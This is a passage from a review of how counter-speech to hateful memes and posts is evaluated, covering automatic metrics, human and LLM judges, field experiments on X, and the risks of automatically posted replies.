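Suppose the reference reply to the wheelchair meme is "He can't climb stairs, and effort has nothing to do with it. The building needs a ramp." The scores below for two other replies ignore punctuation and capitals.

| Reply | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|
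| "Effort won't get a wheelchair up a staircase. A ramp will." | 21 | 0 |
| "He can climb stairs, and effort has everything to do with it. The building needs no ramp." | 82 | 59 |

The reply in the first row makes the same point as the reference, but their longest common subsequence is three words ("effort", "a", "ramp"). The reference has 17 words and the reply 11, so ROUGE-L is 100 × 6 / 28, or 21. The texts share no run of three words, so BLEU-4 is zero. The reply in the second row agrees with the meme. It keeps 14 of the reference's 17 words, but the three it changes reverse the meaning.

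BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling, so "stairs" and "staircase" count as a close match. A language model converts each word into an embedding that depends on the surrounding words, and BERTScore pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. The average similarity for the reply's words gives a precision, the average for the reference's words gives a recall, and the two combine into an F1. A simpler method converts each whole text into one sentence embedding and takes the cosine similarity. *Intent-conditioned and Non-toxic Counterspeech Generation using Multi-Task Instruction Tuning with RLAIF* (2024), the paper behind IntentCONANv2, uses both to check that a reply stays on the topic of the hateful message. A reply that agrees with the hateful message can also pass this check, because it is on the same topic.

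BERTScore values also look high for poor matches. MemeGuard's best version had a ROUGE-L of 15.2 and a BERTScore of 89.0, which Jha and colleagues took as a sign of similar meanings in different words. But their weakest setup had a BERTScore of 73.8 with a ROUGE-L of only 0.7.

### How well these scores match human judgement

In *CSEval*, Hengle, Kumar and colleagues (2025) collected 7,926 replies from five systems and had five experts rate them for relevance, aggressiveness, coherence (whether the reply makes specific, logical arguments) and suitableness (whether someone could post it without editing). The table shows Spearman's rank correlation between each automatic score and the experts' ratings. The correlation is 1 if both put the replies in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated, and negative if one tends to reverse the other.

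| Automatic score | Relevance | Coherence | Suitableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | −0.09 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| BERTScore | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4 as judge | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4 with calibrated instructions | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

ROUGE-L and BERTScore are somewhat informative for scoring generated replies, but BLEU-4 is misleading. Researchers still report all three. For example, *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts* (2025) lists them next to ratings by language models.

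Weak scores can also lead researchers to choose the wrong system. For *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech*, Cima, Miaschi and colleagues (2026) built 36 versions of a reply generator from a Llama 2 model, varying the training data and the information each version received about the conversation and the toxic comment's author. They ranked the versions with automatic scores, many of which used ROUGE, and then showed replies from seven of them to about 4,800 online raters. One group of raters saw only a toxic Reddit comment and the reply, while the other also saw the preceding comment and a summary of the author's past posts.

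The published correlations imply that the two groups of raters put 17 of the 21 pairs of versions in the same order. The automatic ranking agreed with the raters who saw the context on only 6 pairs, and on only 3 when it used BERTScore in place of ROUGE. One version did well on the automatic scores even though about 41% of its replies were unusable because they were under ten tokens, were cut off, or copied at least eight tokens in a row from the toxic comment. The automatic measure of relevance was the overlap between comment and reply, so copying the comment raised it.

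The reversal is largely due to raters scoring the three versions without extra training higher than the four with it, so the study is closer to one comparison than to seven independent ones.

### What human raters judge

Human raters usually score each reply on several criteria, often from 1 to 5.

| Criterion | What raters judge | A reply to the wheelchair meme that should score low |
|---|---|---|
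| Relevance | Whether the reply addresses the topic and the target | "Everyone deserves respect." |
| Fluency | Whether the language is grammatical | "Stairs he not climb, ramp building need." |
| Adequacy | Whether the reply deals with what is wrong in the message | "Don't judge a man by his clothes." |
| Persuasiveness | Whether the reply seems likely to convince someone | "Wrong." |
| Suitableness | Whether someone could post the reply as it is | "Get lost, you idiot." |

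Detailed instructions make ratings of generated replies less arbitrary. In *Is Safer Better?* (2024), a reply scores 5 for relevance only if it addresses the correct topic and target and includes a specific detail from the hateful message. A reply that would fit any hateful message, such as "Everyone deserves respect", scores 2. Fluency no longer distinguishes systems, and Cima and colleagues did not rate it because current models are reliably fluent.

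Studies can use the same name for different criteria. Jha and colleagues describe adequacy as relevance to the meme, whereas Cima and colleagues describe it as suitability as a response to toxic content. Adequacy scores from the two studies are therefore hard to compare.

In *Can NLP Tackle Hate Speech in the Real World?*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 74 computer science publications on counter-speech and found that some used "expert" for staff of organisations that answer hate speech, and others for academics in computing or linguistics. In 26 of the 74, the authors themselves or other academics annotated or evaluated the replies. The five experts who rated replies for CSEval had written papers or theses on hate speech. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.47 in the first round and 0.68 in the second, and they disagreed most about suitableness.

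### Six dimensions of effectiveness

A reply can be fluent and relevant without being effective, so *Effectiveness of Counter-Speech against Abusive Content* (Damo, Cabrio and Villata, 2025) proposes six dimensions of effectiveness based on research into argument and persuasion. The last column gives plausible scores for the reply "Effort won't get a wheelchair up a staircase. A ramp will."

| Dimension | Scale | What earns the top score | Ramp reply |
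|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity | 1–3 | A clear, logical reply directly on the topic | 3 |
| Evidence | 1–3 | Several pieces of supporting information | 1 |
| Rebuttal | 1–3 | Several rebuttals of specific parts of the message | 2 |
| Fairness | 1–3 | Respectful language and no attack on the author | 3 |
| Emotional appeal | 0–1 | Language that evokes emotion | 0 |
| Audience adaptation | 0–1 | The same tone and complexity as the message | 1 |

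The average is 10 / 6, or 1.67, out of a possible 2.33. Adding two statistics about wheelchair access would raise it to 2.00 but might make the reply a worse answer to a joke.

The researchers applied the scheme to 4,214 replies, 3,847 from specialists in the CONAN dataset and 367 from Twitter users. Three doctoral students first labelled 50 replies from each source. Their agreement on rebuttals in CONAN was only 0.21, but it rose to 0.78 after they discussed their disagreements and revised the guidelines. One of the three then labelled the final dataset, so the labels mostly reflect one trained person's reading. The specialists' replies averaged 1.62 and the Twitter replies 1.34. Twitter users made more emotional appeals, while the specialists offered more evidence and were clearer and more respectful.

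Damo, Cabrio and Villata then trained versions of BERT, a small language model, to predict the six scores. The best version also learned how the dimensions influence one another, and it reached an average F1 of 96 on a mixture of CONAN and Twitter replies. Its average fell to 66 when it was trained only on CONAN and tested on the Twitter replies. Even the 66 is inflated, because nearly every reply has the same score for audience adaptation and a model can usually get it right by always predicting that score. Without this dimension, the average is about 60.

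The researchers did not test whether high-scoring replies change anyone's behaviour or beliefs, which they name as a limitation. "Effectiveness" here means that a text has qualities associated with persuasion in earlier research.

### Language models as judges

Human rating is slow and repeatedly exposes people to hateful messages, so researchers have tried using large language models instead. *A Multi-Aspect Framework for Counter Narrative Evaluation using Large Language Models* (Jones, Mo and colleagues, 2024) had models score replies on five aspects from the guidelines of specialist organisations, and reported strong alignment with human scores. Hengle and colleagues went further with Auto-CSEval, the method behind the last row of the CSEval table, in which a model drafts its own scoring steps from examples. The researchers keep the drafts whose scores best match the experts' on 500 replies,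 and the model then revises these drafts using the replies where its scores differed most from the experts'. The method worked fairly well with GPT-4, but the average correlation was only 0.34 with Mistral and 0.28 with Llama 3, both open models.

Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin (2026) reached a much less favourable result in *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech*. They used the 1,400 human-written replies in CSEval, which respond to 1,056 hateful messages. The experts had given 95% of these replies 1 or 2 out of 5 for coherence and half of them the lowest score for suitableness. CSEval also uses these replies as the references for ROUGE and BLEU, so a generated reply can score well by resembling one that the experts considered unfit to post.

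The judges were twelve open models from six families, with 7 to 141 billion parameters, the newest dating from March 2025. The researchers left out closed models because others could not reliably repeat the tests. Each prompt defined the quality being judged, either alone, with scored examples, or with a list of questions to consider. Twelve judges, three kinds of prompt and four qualities give 144 combinations for each of three tasks. In the first task, the judge scored a single reply. In the other two, it chose the better of two replies or called a tie. The two replies answered the same message in one of these tasks (454 pairs) and different messages about the same group in the other (7,047 pairs).

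| Task | Best agreement with experts (kappa) | Combinations better than random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Score one reply | 0.19 | 38 of 144 |
| Compare replies to the same message | 0.25 | 63 of 144 |
| Compare replies to different messages | 0.13 | 65 of 144 |

Qwen 2.5 with 72 billion parameters had the best result on all three tasks. Larger models were somewhat better at comparing replies. Neither the examples nor the questions consistently helped. On suitableness, no combination beat random answers when scoring single replies or comparing replies to the same message.

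The judges were better at ordering replies than at scoring them, with rank correlations of up to 0.43. Suppose the experts give four replies 1, 1, 2 and 2, and a judge gives them 3, 3, 4 and 4. The order is identical, so the rank correlation is 1, but kappa is 0 because each of the judge's scores is two points too high. A platform that posted every reply the judge scored at least 3 would post all four, although the experts gave none of them more than 2.

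Alali and colleagues found two systematic faults in language models used as judges. Four of the twelve models gave a score of 1 to every reply in 47 of their 48 combinations. The models also agreed with one another far more than with the experts. When comparing the coherence of two replies to the same message, OLMo 2 had a kappa of 0.76 with Llama 3.3 and 0.21 with the experts. On suitableness, OLMo 2 agreed with other models at up to 0.75 and with the experts hardly at all. The models seem to apply a shared standard for good replies that differs from the experts' standard.

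Agreement with the experts also varied by the group under attack, but it was not consistently higher or lower for any group, and many of the figures are based on few pairs. Fewer than 25 of the 1,400 replies concern disabled people, so the study gives little evidence of how well a model would judge replies to the wheelchair meme. A language model used as a judge may change its choice when the order of two replies is swapped, a known weakness that the researchers did not test for.

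These results do not refute the earlier ones, because GPT-4 was not among the judges and nobody calibrated the instructions against expert scores. Replies from five systems of very different ability are also easier to rank than human replies that nearly all scored 1 or 2. Both studies found weak agreement between open models and experts.

Agreement between judges is therefore poor evidence that they are right. In their 2026 experiment with stereotype labels, Damo and colleagues supported their automatic scores by showing that three language models agreed with one another. Two of the three had also written replies in the experiment. The judge Llama 3.1 8B had given every reply the same score in Alali's tests, although Damo and colleagues told their judges to use the full scale. The experiment's ratings by native speakers are stronger evidence than its automatic scores.

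A scorer that is unreliable on single replies may still rank systems correctly, because random errors partly cancel out over many replies. In *Validating Automatic Evaluation of Controllable Counterspeech Generation*, Zheng, Ross and Magdy (2026) trained classifiers to recognise five features of replies and used them to rank six language models. The rankings nearly matched those of two experts for denouncing, facts and pointing out hypocrisy, but did not match reliably for empathy and stance towards the author. A good F1 did not guarantee a good ranking, since the empathy classifier had an F1 of 81 and the hypocrisy classifier had the lowest of the five, 64. Researchers therefore have to check each feature's ranking against human judgments.

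### Rated persuasiveness

A score that matched human ratings perfectly would still measure only what raters believe about a reply. Cima and colleagues asked raters how likely a reply was to get the toxic commenter to return and be more civil, and how likely it was to steer the conversation back to civility. The raters had not written the toxic comments or taken part in the conversations, so they were predicting how strangers would react.

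Such predictions depend heavily on the rater and the setting. Raters who saw the surrounding conversation found the same replies more persuasive, and older raters gave lower scores. Replies in the formal style of a moderator did best, although raters also found them the most artificial. The raters agreed poorly on which replies were better, and most of their scores fell in the middle or upper part of the scale. The best version, which used the recent conversation and ten of the author's earlier posts, was rated significantly more likely than the basic one to persuade the author, but only by raters who did not see that context.

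Ratings can help reject many bad replies by checking whether they are on topic, polite and free of obvious errors, but they can't show whether a reply would lead the person who posted the wheelchair meme to delete it or change how a bystander thinks about disabled people. Measuring those effects requires comparing what people write or believe after seeing a reply with what similar people write or believe without seeing one. Cima and colleagues themselves cite a field experiment in which replies tailored to hateful posts made the people who wrote those posts more toxic.

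## Whether counter-speech changes what people write and think

Several research teams have made such comparisons on Twitter, now called X. They find people who have just posted something hateful, randomly choose which of them get a public reply, and then watch the accounts for a few weeks. The groups should be alike apart from the reply, so a clear difference in their later behavior is probably its effect.

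These studies often report effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people vary on an outcome. An effect of 0.2 SD usually counts as small. They also report a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the reply did nothing. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if p is below 0.05. A study with many tests is likely to get some significant results by luck, so some researchers also adjust p for the number of tests.

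### Replies written by people

Hangartner, Gennaro and colleagues (2021), in *Empathy-based counterspeech can reduce racist hate speech*, compared three kinds of reply to racist and xenophobic tweets in English. Between November 2020 and January 2021, they replied within 24 hours of a tweet, using one of six accounts that did not indicate gender, ethnicity or nationality. To evoke empathy, they wrote that such language hurts the targeted group. As a warning, they reminded the author that friends and family could see the tweet. For humour, they posted a picture of an animal with a caption such as "Please stop tweeting". The final sample had 1,350 users, of whom 538 received no reply.

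Tweet authors assigned an empathy reply were 8.4 percentage points more likely to delete the tweet than those assigned no reply (0.21 SD, p = 0.009, or 0.053 after adjustment). The empathy group had 259 people, so this amounts to about 22 more deletions. People in this group also posted an average of 1.3 fewer xenophobic tweets over the next four weeks (0.10 SD, p = 0.056). Warning and humorous replies had no consistent effect on any of the six outcomes.

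The drop in xenophobic tweets does not necessarily mean that anyone became less hostile. The empathy group posted about 92 fewer tweets of all kinds, and the share of their tweets that was xenophobic did not change significantly. Some people may have tweeted less because a stranger had criticised them. Hangartner and colleagues call for more attention to such chilling effects.

A follow-up, *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups* (Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues, 2025), compared a plain expression of disapproval with three ways of evoking empathy. The experiment ran from November 2021 to January 2022 and covered 2,102 users, mostly in the United States, of whom 632 received no reply. The table shows the messages, adapted to the wheelchair meme, and how much each type raised the rate of deletion compared with no reply. The p-values are unadjusted.

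| Type of message | Version for the wheelchair meme | Effect on deletion | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagining the other person's view | "How would you feel if you used a wheelchair and saw this?" | 0.125 SD | 0.063 |
| Recalling a similar experience | "Remember when someone last mocked you online? That's what this is like for him." | 0.172 SD | 0.013 |
| Hearing about someone's experience | "My colleague uses a wheelchair, and jokes like this hurt her." | 0.124 SD | 0.050 |
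| Disapproval | "I get that you're joking, but you shouldn't post things like this." | 0.061 SD | 0.313 |

Together, the three empathetic messages raised deletions from 5.1% to 8.7% (0.14 SD, p = 0.003), or about one additional deletion for every 28 replies. They did not significantly reduce the share of later tweets that were xenophobic, and none of them did significantly better than disapproval. The message about a colleague, which is closest to the first experiment's empathy reply, had a little over half that reply's effect on deletion.

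The researchers read the 418 answers that authors wrote to the counter-speech and classed only 13 as apologetic and 225 as neutral. In the other 180, the authors repeated the hostility or attacked the account that had replied. According to *Echoes of Discord* (2025), a reply might reawaken an author's empathy, or the author might see it as coercion and hold on to the original belief more firmly.

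*Collective moderation of hate, toxicity, and extremity in online discussions* covers unprompted replies in more than 130,000 discussions on German Twitter over four years, starting in 2015. Straightforward opinions without insults were followed by the least hate, even when they contained no facts. Sarcasm sometimes helped too, especially when organised extreme groups were present. The researchers matched similar cases to make the comparison fairer, but the replies were not randomly assigned, and people may offer calm opinions mainly in discussions that are already calm.

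### Replies written by a language model

A language model can tailor every reply to the post it answers, which would take people far too long on a large platform. Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024), in *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, tested whether this helps. In June and July 2024, they randomly divided X users who had posted hateful content into five groups, with 2,664 users in the final analysis. One group received no reply, two received fixed messages that people had written in advance, and two received replies that Meta's Llama 3 wrote for the particular post. For each type of reply, one group received messages based on empathy and the other received warnings, such as that hateful posts can damage the author's reputation.

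The model's replies were respectful and 30 to 40 words long. The researchers checked them, then posted them from accounts that looked like those of ordinary users, without disclosing that a model had written them. For two weeks they tracked deletions, the number of hateful posts (counted by a classifier) and the change in the average toxicity of each user's posts.

| Reply | Deleted the post | Hateful posts afterwards | Change in toxicity |
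|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.13% | 9.07 | +3.44% |
| Fixed, empathy | 3.94% | 9.20 | +2.99% |
| Fixed, warning | 7.72% | 8.04 | +1.88% |
| Fitted to the post, empathy | 3.74% | 8.18 | +9.74% |
| Fitted to the post, warning | 5.21% | 9.16 | +4.54% |

After adjusting for the users' characteristics and earlier posts, Bär and colleagues found two significant differences from the group without replies. Users who received the fixed warning wrote 1.03 fewer hateful posts (p = 0.022), or about 11% fewer. Users who received a tailored empathy reply were 2.9 percentage points less likely to delete their post (p = 0.035).

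Fitted replies also did worse than fixed ones on two outcomes. Fitted warnings led to 0.84 more hateful posts than fixed warnings (p = 0.032), and fitted empathy replies raised toxicity by 2.8 points more than fixed ones did (p = 0.048).

This is good evidence that the fitted replies did not help, but weaker evidence that they did harm. Four of the 18 comparisons in the main analysis are significant, while chance alone would produce about one. The p-values are unadjusted, and none of the four would remain significant under the strictest correction, which would require a p-value below about 0.003. The result for fitted warnings also lost significance (p = 0.107) in an analysis that treated paying subscribers separately.

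The language model can't be the cause of all the bad results either, because the fixed empathy messages, which people had written, also seemed to lower deletions, by 2.6 percentage points (p = 0.055). Hangartner and colleagues had found the opposite on the same platform less than four years earlier, although Bär and colleagues based their fixed messages on that study. The results for warnings also changed, from no effect in the earlier study to the only clear success in the later one.

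Bär and colleagues suggest that X has become more hostile and that users now face fewer repercussions for what they post. That is plausible, but the wording of the messages and the selection of posts also differed. Bär and colleagues consider their sample too large to have missed small benefits, although it was split into five groups. If these were about equal in size, the experiment had only a slightly better than even chance of detecting an effect on deletion as large as the one Gennaro and colleagues found.

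Some of the posts were also poor candidates for counter-speech. The researchers searched for keywords such as "nazi" and "parasite", then checked the results by hand. Their published examples include a post calling a US president a Nazi and another calling an investor a parasite. Both insult individuals, and the first would be offensive but not hateful under the Facebook definition. Someone who wrote such a post might reasonably feel misunderstood if they got a reply about hate speech.

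### Why tailored replies did well in one study and badly in another

Cima and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion in July 2026, when online raters rated the best tailored replies to toxic Reddit comments more persuasive than generic ones. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because the teams used "generic" to mean different things.

| Study | Generic reply | Contextualised reply |
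|---|---|---|
| Bär and colleagues | A fixed message written in advance | A model's reply to the hateful post |
| Cima and colleagues | A model's reply to the toxic comment | A model's reply to the comment, the conversation before it and, in some versions, the author's earlier posts |

Cima and colleagues' generic replies are close to Bär and colleagues' contextualised ones. A fixed reply to the wheelchair meme might be "Posts like this can damage your reputation." A reply to the meme itself could mention the stairs. If someone earlier in the thread had complained about the cost of ramps, a reply to the conversation could answer that as well. Bär and colleagues compared the first kind of reply with the second, and Cima and colleagues compared the second with the third. Both could be right if a fixed warning works better than a reply fitted to the meme, and the fitted reply improves somewhat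 when the model is also given the conversation.

The additional information did not guarantee a good reply. With both the conversation and the author's earlier posts, the original model always wrote something that served as moderation, such as asking the author to stop or appealing to a norm. After training on existing counter-speech and Reddit conversations, the same model with the same information failed to do so 90.6% of the time. Much of the tailored versions' poor performance therefore came from their training data, which included Multi-Target CONAN, a data set whose replies argue against a claim without addressing its author.

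The studies also measured different outcomes. Bär and colleagues counted what authors did, whereas the raters in the other study predicted it. Raters may favor qualities, such as length, that make little difference to the author. The best tailored replies averaged 74 tokens, against 56 for the generic ones.

The recipient of a detailed reply can also feel publicly scolded, even if an observer finds the reply thoughtful. An author might be unsettled that a stranger has drawn on ten of their old posts, while a rater would have little reason to be. The comments also differed. Cima and colleagues used 128 toxic comments from political forums. Most were obscene or insulting, and many would not count as hate speech.

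Disclosure is a less certain explanation. Bär and colleagues suggest that people who received the fitted replies may have recognised them as machine-written and felt deceived, but the researchers did not ask them. In the other study, replies that sounded machine-written could still be rated well, but the raters knew they were in a study and had not been deceived about who was speaking. Neither study randomly assigned people to be told that a machine had written the reply, so the results cannot show whether disclosure matters.

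The studies define "generic" differently and measure different outcomes, which is enough to explain their disagreement. Where they overlap, the field experiment is the better guide to what authors will do, even though its results are statistically fragile. An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning authors to receive fixed replies, replies to the post or replies to the whole conversation, then counting deletions and later posts.

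### Effects on bystanders

A reply can influence other readers even if it fails to persuade the author. Gennaro and colleagues counted likes and retweets of the original xenophobic tweet over four weeks. Tweets that received one of the three empathetic messages averaged 0.91 likes, compared with 1.98 for tweets without a reply (a difference of 0.133 SD, p = 0.040, or 0.080 after adjustment). They also averaged fewer retweets (0.14 compared with 0.28), but this difference was not significant.

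Deleted tweets counted as having no likes, so some of the reduction comes from authors deleting their posts. But the empathetic messages led authors to delete only about 4% more tweets, which could not halve the average number of likes unless those tweets were unusually popular. The replies probably also discouraged some bystanders from liking the tweets. These bystanders may have been persuaded, or reluctant to publicly support something another user had just criticised.

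In *LLM generated responses to mitigate the impact of hate speech*, Podolak, Łukasik and colleagues (2023) posted 753 automatically generated replies under tweets attacking Ukrainian refugees in Poland. Engagement fell by more than 20% on tweets with at least ten views. This suggests that machine-written replies can reduce the attention a hateful post gets, even if they have no effect on its author, but it does not show that readers thought better of refugees.

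In *Echoes of Norms*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) questioned 52 bystanders in China, aged 18 to 27, using a simulated discussion site with hateful posts about gender, race, region or occupation. Each person chose eight topics and saw one hateful post on each, followed by a reply from a bot with a "platform" label. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the replies in eight styles, each combining reasoning or emotion, a positive or negative tone, and a question or a statement.

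Participants rated the bot's credibility 3.33 out of 5 on average, but the strength of its reasons only 2.84. Their confidence in answering hate and their willingness to join in rose only slightly after they read its replies. Wang and colleagues had no group that saw hateful posts without a reply, so even this small rise could come from asking people the same questions twice.

Replies based on reasoning scored better than emotional ones on quality and acceptance, with effect sizes (Cohen's f) of 0.21 and 0.24, where 0.1 is small and 0.25 is medium. None of the three style features had a significant effect on confidence or willingness to take part. The test of tone gave p = 0.198, yet Wang and colleagues conclude that a positive tone encourages people to act.

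The preference for reasoning seems to contradict the success of empathy with authors on Twitter, but this may be partly because of who is speaking. Some participants found expressions of solidarity from a bot hollow, and one called the bot "just a void machine". An account that appears human can say that a post hurts a friend without provoking that objection.

In interviews, the participants described four reactions to the bot:

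- A good reply gave some of them ideas for their own.
- Others felt that a good reply relieved them of the need to write one.
- A poor reply discouraged some, who reasoned that if the bot could not answer the post, they could not either.
- It prompted others to step in and correct it.

Such opposite reactions can cancel out in an average, which may be one reason the measured change was small. The researchers had also recruited people who opposed hate speech but usually stayed silent, so the study provides little evidence about bystanders who found the hateful post convincing or had no opinion.

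### Effects on the people attacked

None of these experiments directly measured whether counter-speech benefits the people under attack. The table shows which effects each of them did measure.

| Study | Effects on the author | Effects on bystanders | Effects on the people attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hangartner and colleagues | Deletions, later tweets | Not measured | Not measured |
| Gennaro and colleagues | Deletions, later tweets, answers to the reply | Likes and retweets | Not measured |
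| Bär and colleagues | Deletions, later posts, toxicity | Not measured | Not measured |
| Podolak and colleagues | Not measured | Engagement | Not measured |
| Wang and colleagues | Not measured | Ratings, confidence, willingness to take part | Not measured |
| Cima and colleagues | Raters' predictions | Raters' predictions about the conversation | Not measured |

Deletions indirectly help the people attacked, since fewer of them will see the post. Some participants in the Chinese study said the bot reassured them. Some may have belonged to a group under attack, since 27 of the 52 were women and some posts were about gender, but they answered as bystanders. Chung and colleagues report in their review that some research finds counter-speech makes targets feel more empowered.

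### The wider pattern

Chung and colleagues conclude that the results depend heavily on study design and what researchers measure, as well as on the speaker, the group attacked and the strategy. Some of the studies they reviewed found less hate after counter-speech, and others found more. Results also varied in the Twitter experiments, where the effect of empathy changed direction between 2021 and 2024. Recommending one strategy for every platform would be premature.

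The review recommends testing counter-speech in real settings and agreeing on which outcomes matter. Progress has been slow. *Beyond automation* (Cosola, Paciello and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 papers found in a January 2026 search of three databases. In these papers, people helped write or assess machine-generated counter-speech. Only a few tested replies in real interactions or measured long-term effects. Most relied on automatic scores or annotators' judgements, although their stated aim was often to reduce hate speech.

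The evidence also covers a narrow range of conditions. *Assessing How Hate, Counterspeech, and Toxicity Affect Hate Group Newcomers* (2024) observes that most studies of counter-speech cover only X and focus mainly on replies to racist content. In the three field experiments on authors, each person received one reply, and the researchers followed them for at most four weeks. These experiments can't show whether replying to every hateful post on a platform would have a larger effect over time or whether users would learn to ignore the replies.

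### What might not carry over to memes

None of the experiments described here was designed to test replies to hateful memes. The closest is the humour group in the first Twitter experiment, where researchers replied to hateful text with animal memes. The captions only asked the author to stop tweeting, so the memes' lack of effect is weak evidence about whether a counter-meme that answers a particular insult would work.

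The three field experiments on authors would not have included the wheelchair meme, because the researchers found posts by searching for slurs, group names and similar words, and the meme's caption contains none. Two of the three teams also left out tweets that seemed sarcastic, and most memes are jokes. Disabled people were not among the groups these experiments covered.

Results could well differ depending on whom the hateful comments attack. The Dangerous Speech Project's *Counterspeech annotated bib 2024* (2021), a list of studies with short summaries, describes research in which people became more willing to flag or answer hateful comments only when the comments attacked women.

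A reply to a hateful joke also has to do more than a reply to a slur. An author who used a slur can hardly deny using it, so "language like this hurts people" is a clear objection. A reply to the wheelchair meme must first explain why the joke is an insult. The author can then answer that the joke was only about effort, which moves the argument from the harm to the meaning of the joke. Bystanders who had not noticed the insult might learn something from the explanation, but others might find it humourless and side with the author.

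An empathy message also has to name the people the post attacks. In the field experiments, people checked each post before anyone replied, but an automatic system for memes would have to identify the target itself and would often get it wrong.

Deletion is also a weaker measure of success for memes than for text. People who post a hateful sentence on Twitter usually wrote it themselves, but a meme may have come from somewhere else, and other people may already have saved and shared it. If the poster deletes it, those copies stay up without the reply. Likes are harder to interpret too, because some people who like a meme may just enjoy the picture. An experiment on memes would therefore need to track the image across accounts and ask bystanders what they thought it meant, in addition to counting deletions and likes.

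## What goes wrong when replies are automatic

A fully automatic system posts replies that nobody has checked, so a mistake about the label, the target or the facts reaches the poster and everyone following the thread. The most common mistake would probably be replying to a harmless meme.

### Replies to harmless memes

Assume that people post one million memes on a platform and that 1% of them are hateful. Assume also that the detector catches 80% of the hateful memes and wrongly flags 20% of the rest. These round figures are assumptions, not measurements. The detector then flags

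10,000 × 0.80 = 8,000 hateful memes

990,000 × 0.20 = 198,000 harmless memes.

If the system answers every meme it flags, it sends 8,000 deserved replies and 198,000 undeserved ones, or about 25 undeserved for each deserved. Another 2,000 hateful memes get no reply. The person who posted the sofa meme could easily be among the 198,000, and would be told in public that a joke about a lazy man insults disabled people.

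A benchmark in which half the memes are hateful hides the detector's low precision on the platform. On 1,000 memes from such a benchmark, the same detector flags 400 hateful and 100 harmless ones, so its precision and F1 are both 80%. On the platform, its precision is 3.9% and its F1 is about 7%. Accuracy is 80% in both places, so it doesn't reflect the drop in precision.

The assumed error rates are close to those of a real system. The PEST system of Rizwan and colleagues, using GPT-4o, caught 84% of the hateful Facebook memes and wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless ones. Those harmless memes include confounders made to fool detectors, so the system would probably flag a smaller share of everyday harmless memes. But for half the replies to go to hateful memes, the detector could wrongly flag only about 0.8% of harmless ones.

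Evidence from ordinary posts supports this. *HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) sampled 240,000 tweets at random from one day in September 2022, covering eight languages and four English-speaking countries. Three people labelled each tweet, and on average 0.7% were hateful. The study scored public detectors by average precision, which summarises precision over all thresholds. A detector that guesses at random scores roughly the share of posts that are hateful. The detectors averaged 87.2% on hand-written test sentences, 40% on academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. Platforms' private detectors may do better, and the study covers text, not memes.

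Among the 50 tweets that the best detector scored as most hateful in each language or country, an average of 32% were offensive but not hateful, such as insults without a protected target. Other errors were neutral tweets that mentioned hate speech, for example to ask who had said it.

Raising the threshold reduces undeserved replies but also means more hate is missed. The rates in this table are invented to show the pattern.

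| Hateful memes caught | Harmless memes flagged | Deserved replies | Undeserved replies | Hateful memes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 8,000 | 198,000 | 2,000 |
| 60% | 5% | 6,000 | 49,500 | 4,000 |
| 40% | 1% | 4,000 | 9,900 | 6,000 |
| 20% | 0.1% | 2,000 | 990 | 8,000 |

The trade-off may be worse in practice. When Tonneau and colleagues flagged the 1% of tweets with the highest scores, they caught only 20% to 40% of the hateful tweets in most languages and countries. If 0.7% of all tweets are hateful, 14% to 28% of the flagged tweets would be hateful, so automatic replies would go to about three to six non-hateful tweets for every hateful one.

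A high threshold still makes sense for public replies because an undeserved reply does new harm, while a missed meme leaves things as they would be without the system. A private warning could use a lower threshold because only the poster would see a mistake.

### Replies that defend the wrong people

A correctly flagged meme can still get a reply about the wrong group. Even ExPO-HM, Mei and colleagues' system, had an F1 of only 51.9 for disability. If a system mistook the wheelchair meme for an attack on old people, it might reply, "Older people deserve our respect." The poster could laugh this off, and a disabled reader would see that the reply didn't address the insult. If the man in the photograph were Black, a reply about racism would also bring race into a joke that wasn't about race.

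Better training helps, as ExPO-HM's lead over its baseline showed. The system can also answer the claim without naming a group. For example, "He can't climb stairs, and effort has nothing to do with it" is right even if the system has misidentified the target. But this works only if the system can detect when it is needed, and ExPO-HM's average confidence was very high for both right and wrong decisions, though lower for the wrong ones.

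People from the groups under attack may also judge replies more strictly. In *Beating Hateful Narratives on Social Media with Facts*, 26 volunteers rated replies to ten hateful messages. Volunteers who belonged to at least one of the attacked groups considered 43% of the replies effective, while the other volunteers considered 53% effective. When the replies drew on retrieved documents, the figures rose to 68% and 71%. The sample is small, but the result is a good reason to have members of the attacked groups test a system before it posts anything.

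### Replies that repeat the stereotype

The caption of the wheelchair meme mentions neither disability nor laziness. The reply "Disabled people aren't lazy" mentions both, and some readers would first encounter the stereotype there. In *Guardians and Offenders*, a survey of 372 studies on language models and harmful content, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that models can produce biased statements and so add to the problem they are meant to reduce.

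Damo and colleagues looked for replies that support the hateful message, using a classifier that estimates the probability that one text follows logically from another. The table shows the classifier's average estimate for replies by Llama, one of the models they tested. A lower estimate is better.

| Information given to Llama | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message only | 0.23 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
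| Message and stereotype | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| Message, stereotype and labels | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

A high score does not prove that a reply agrees with the hate. For example, "This post insults women" can be inferred from an insulting post without endorsing it. Still, the large fall in scores across all three languages suggests that labels for the scope of the stereotype and the kind of trait make replies oppose the message more clearly.

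The same labels can make a reply repeat more of the insult. In the published example about abortion, the reply written from the message alone never repeats the insult, while the reply written with all the added information quotes a sexual insult to reject it. In all three languages, Llama's replies also became slightly more similar in meaning to the hateful messages. Raters scored the quality of the replies, but the study did not test whether readers remember the rebuttal or the stereotype.

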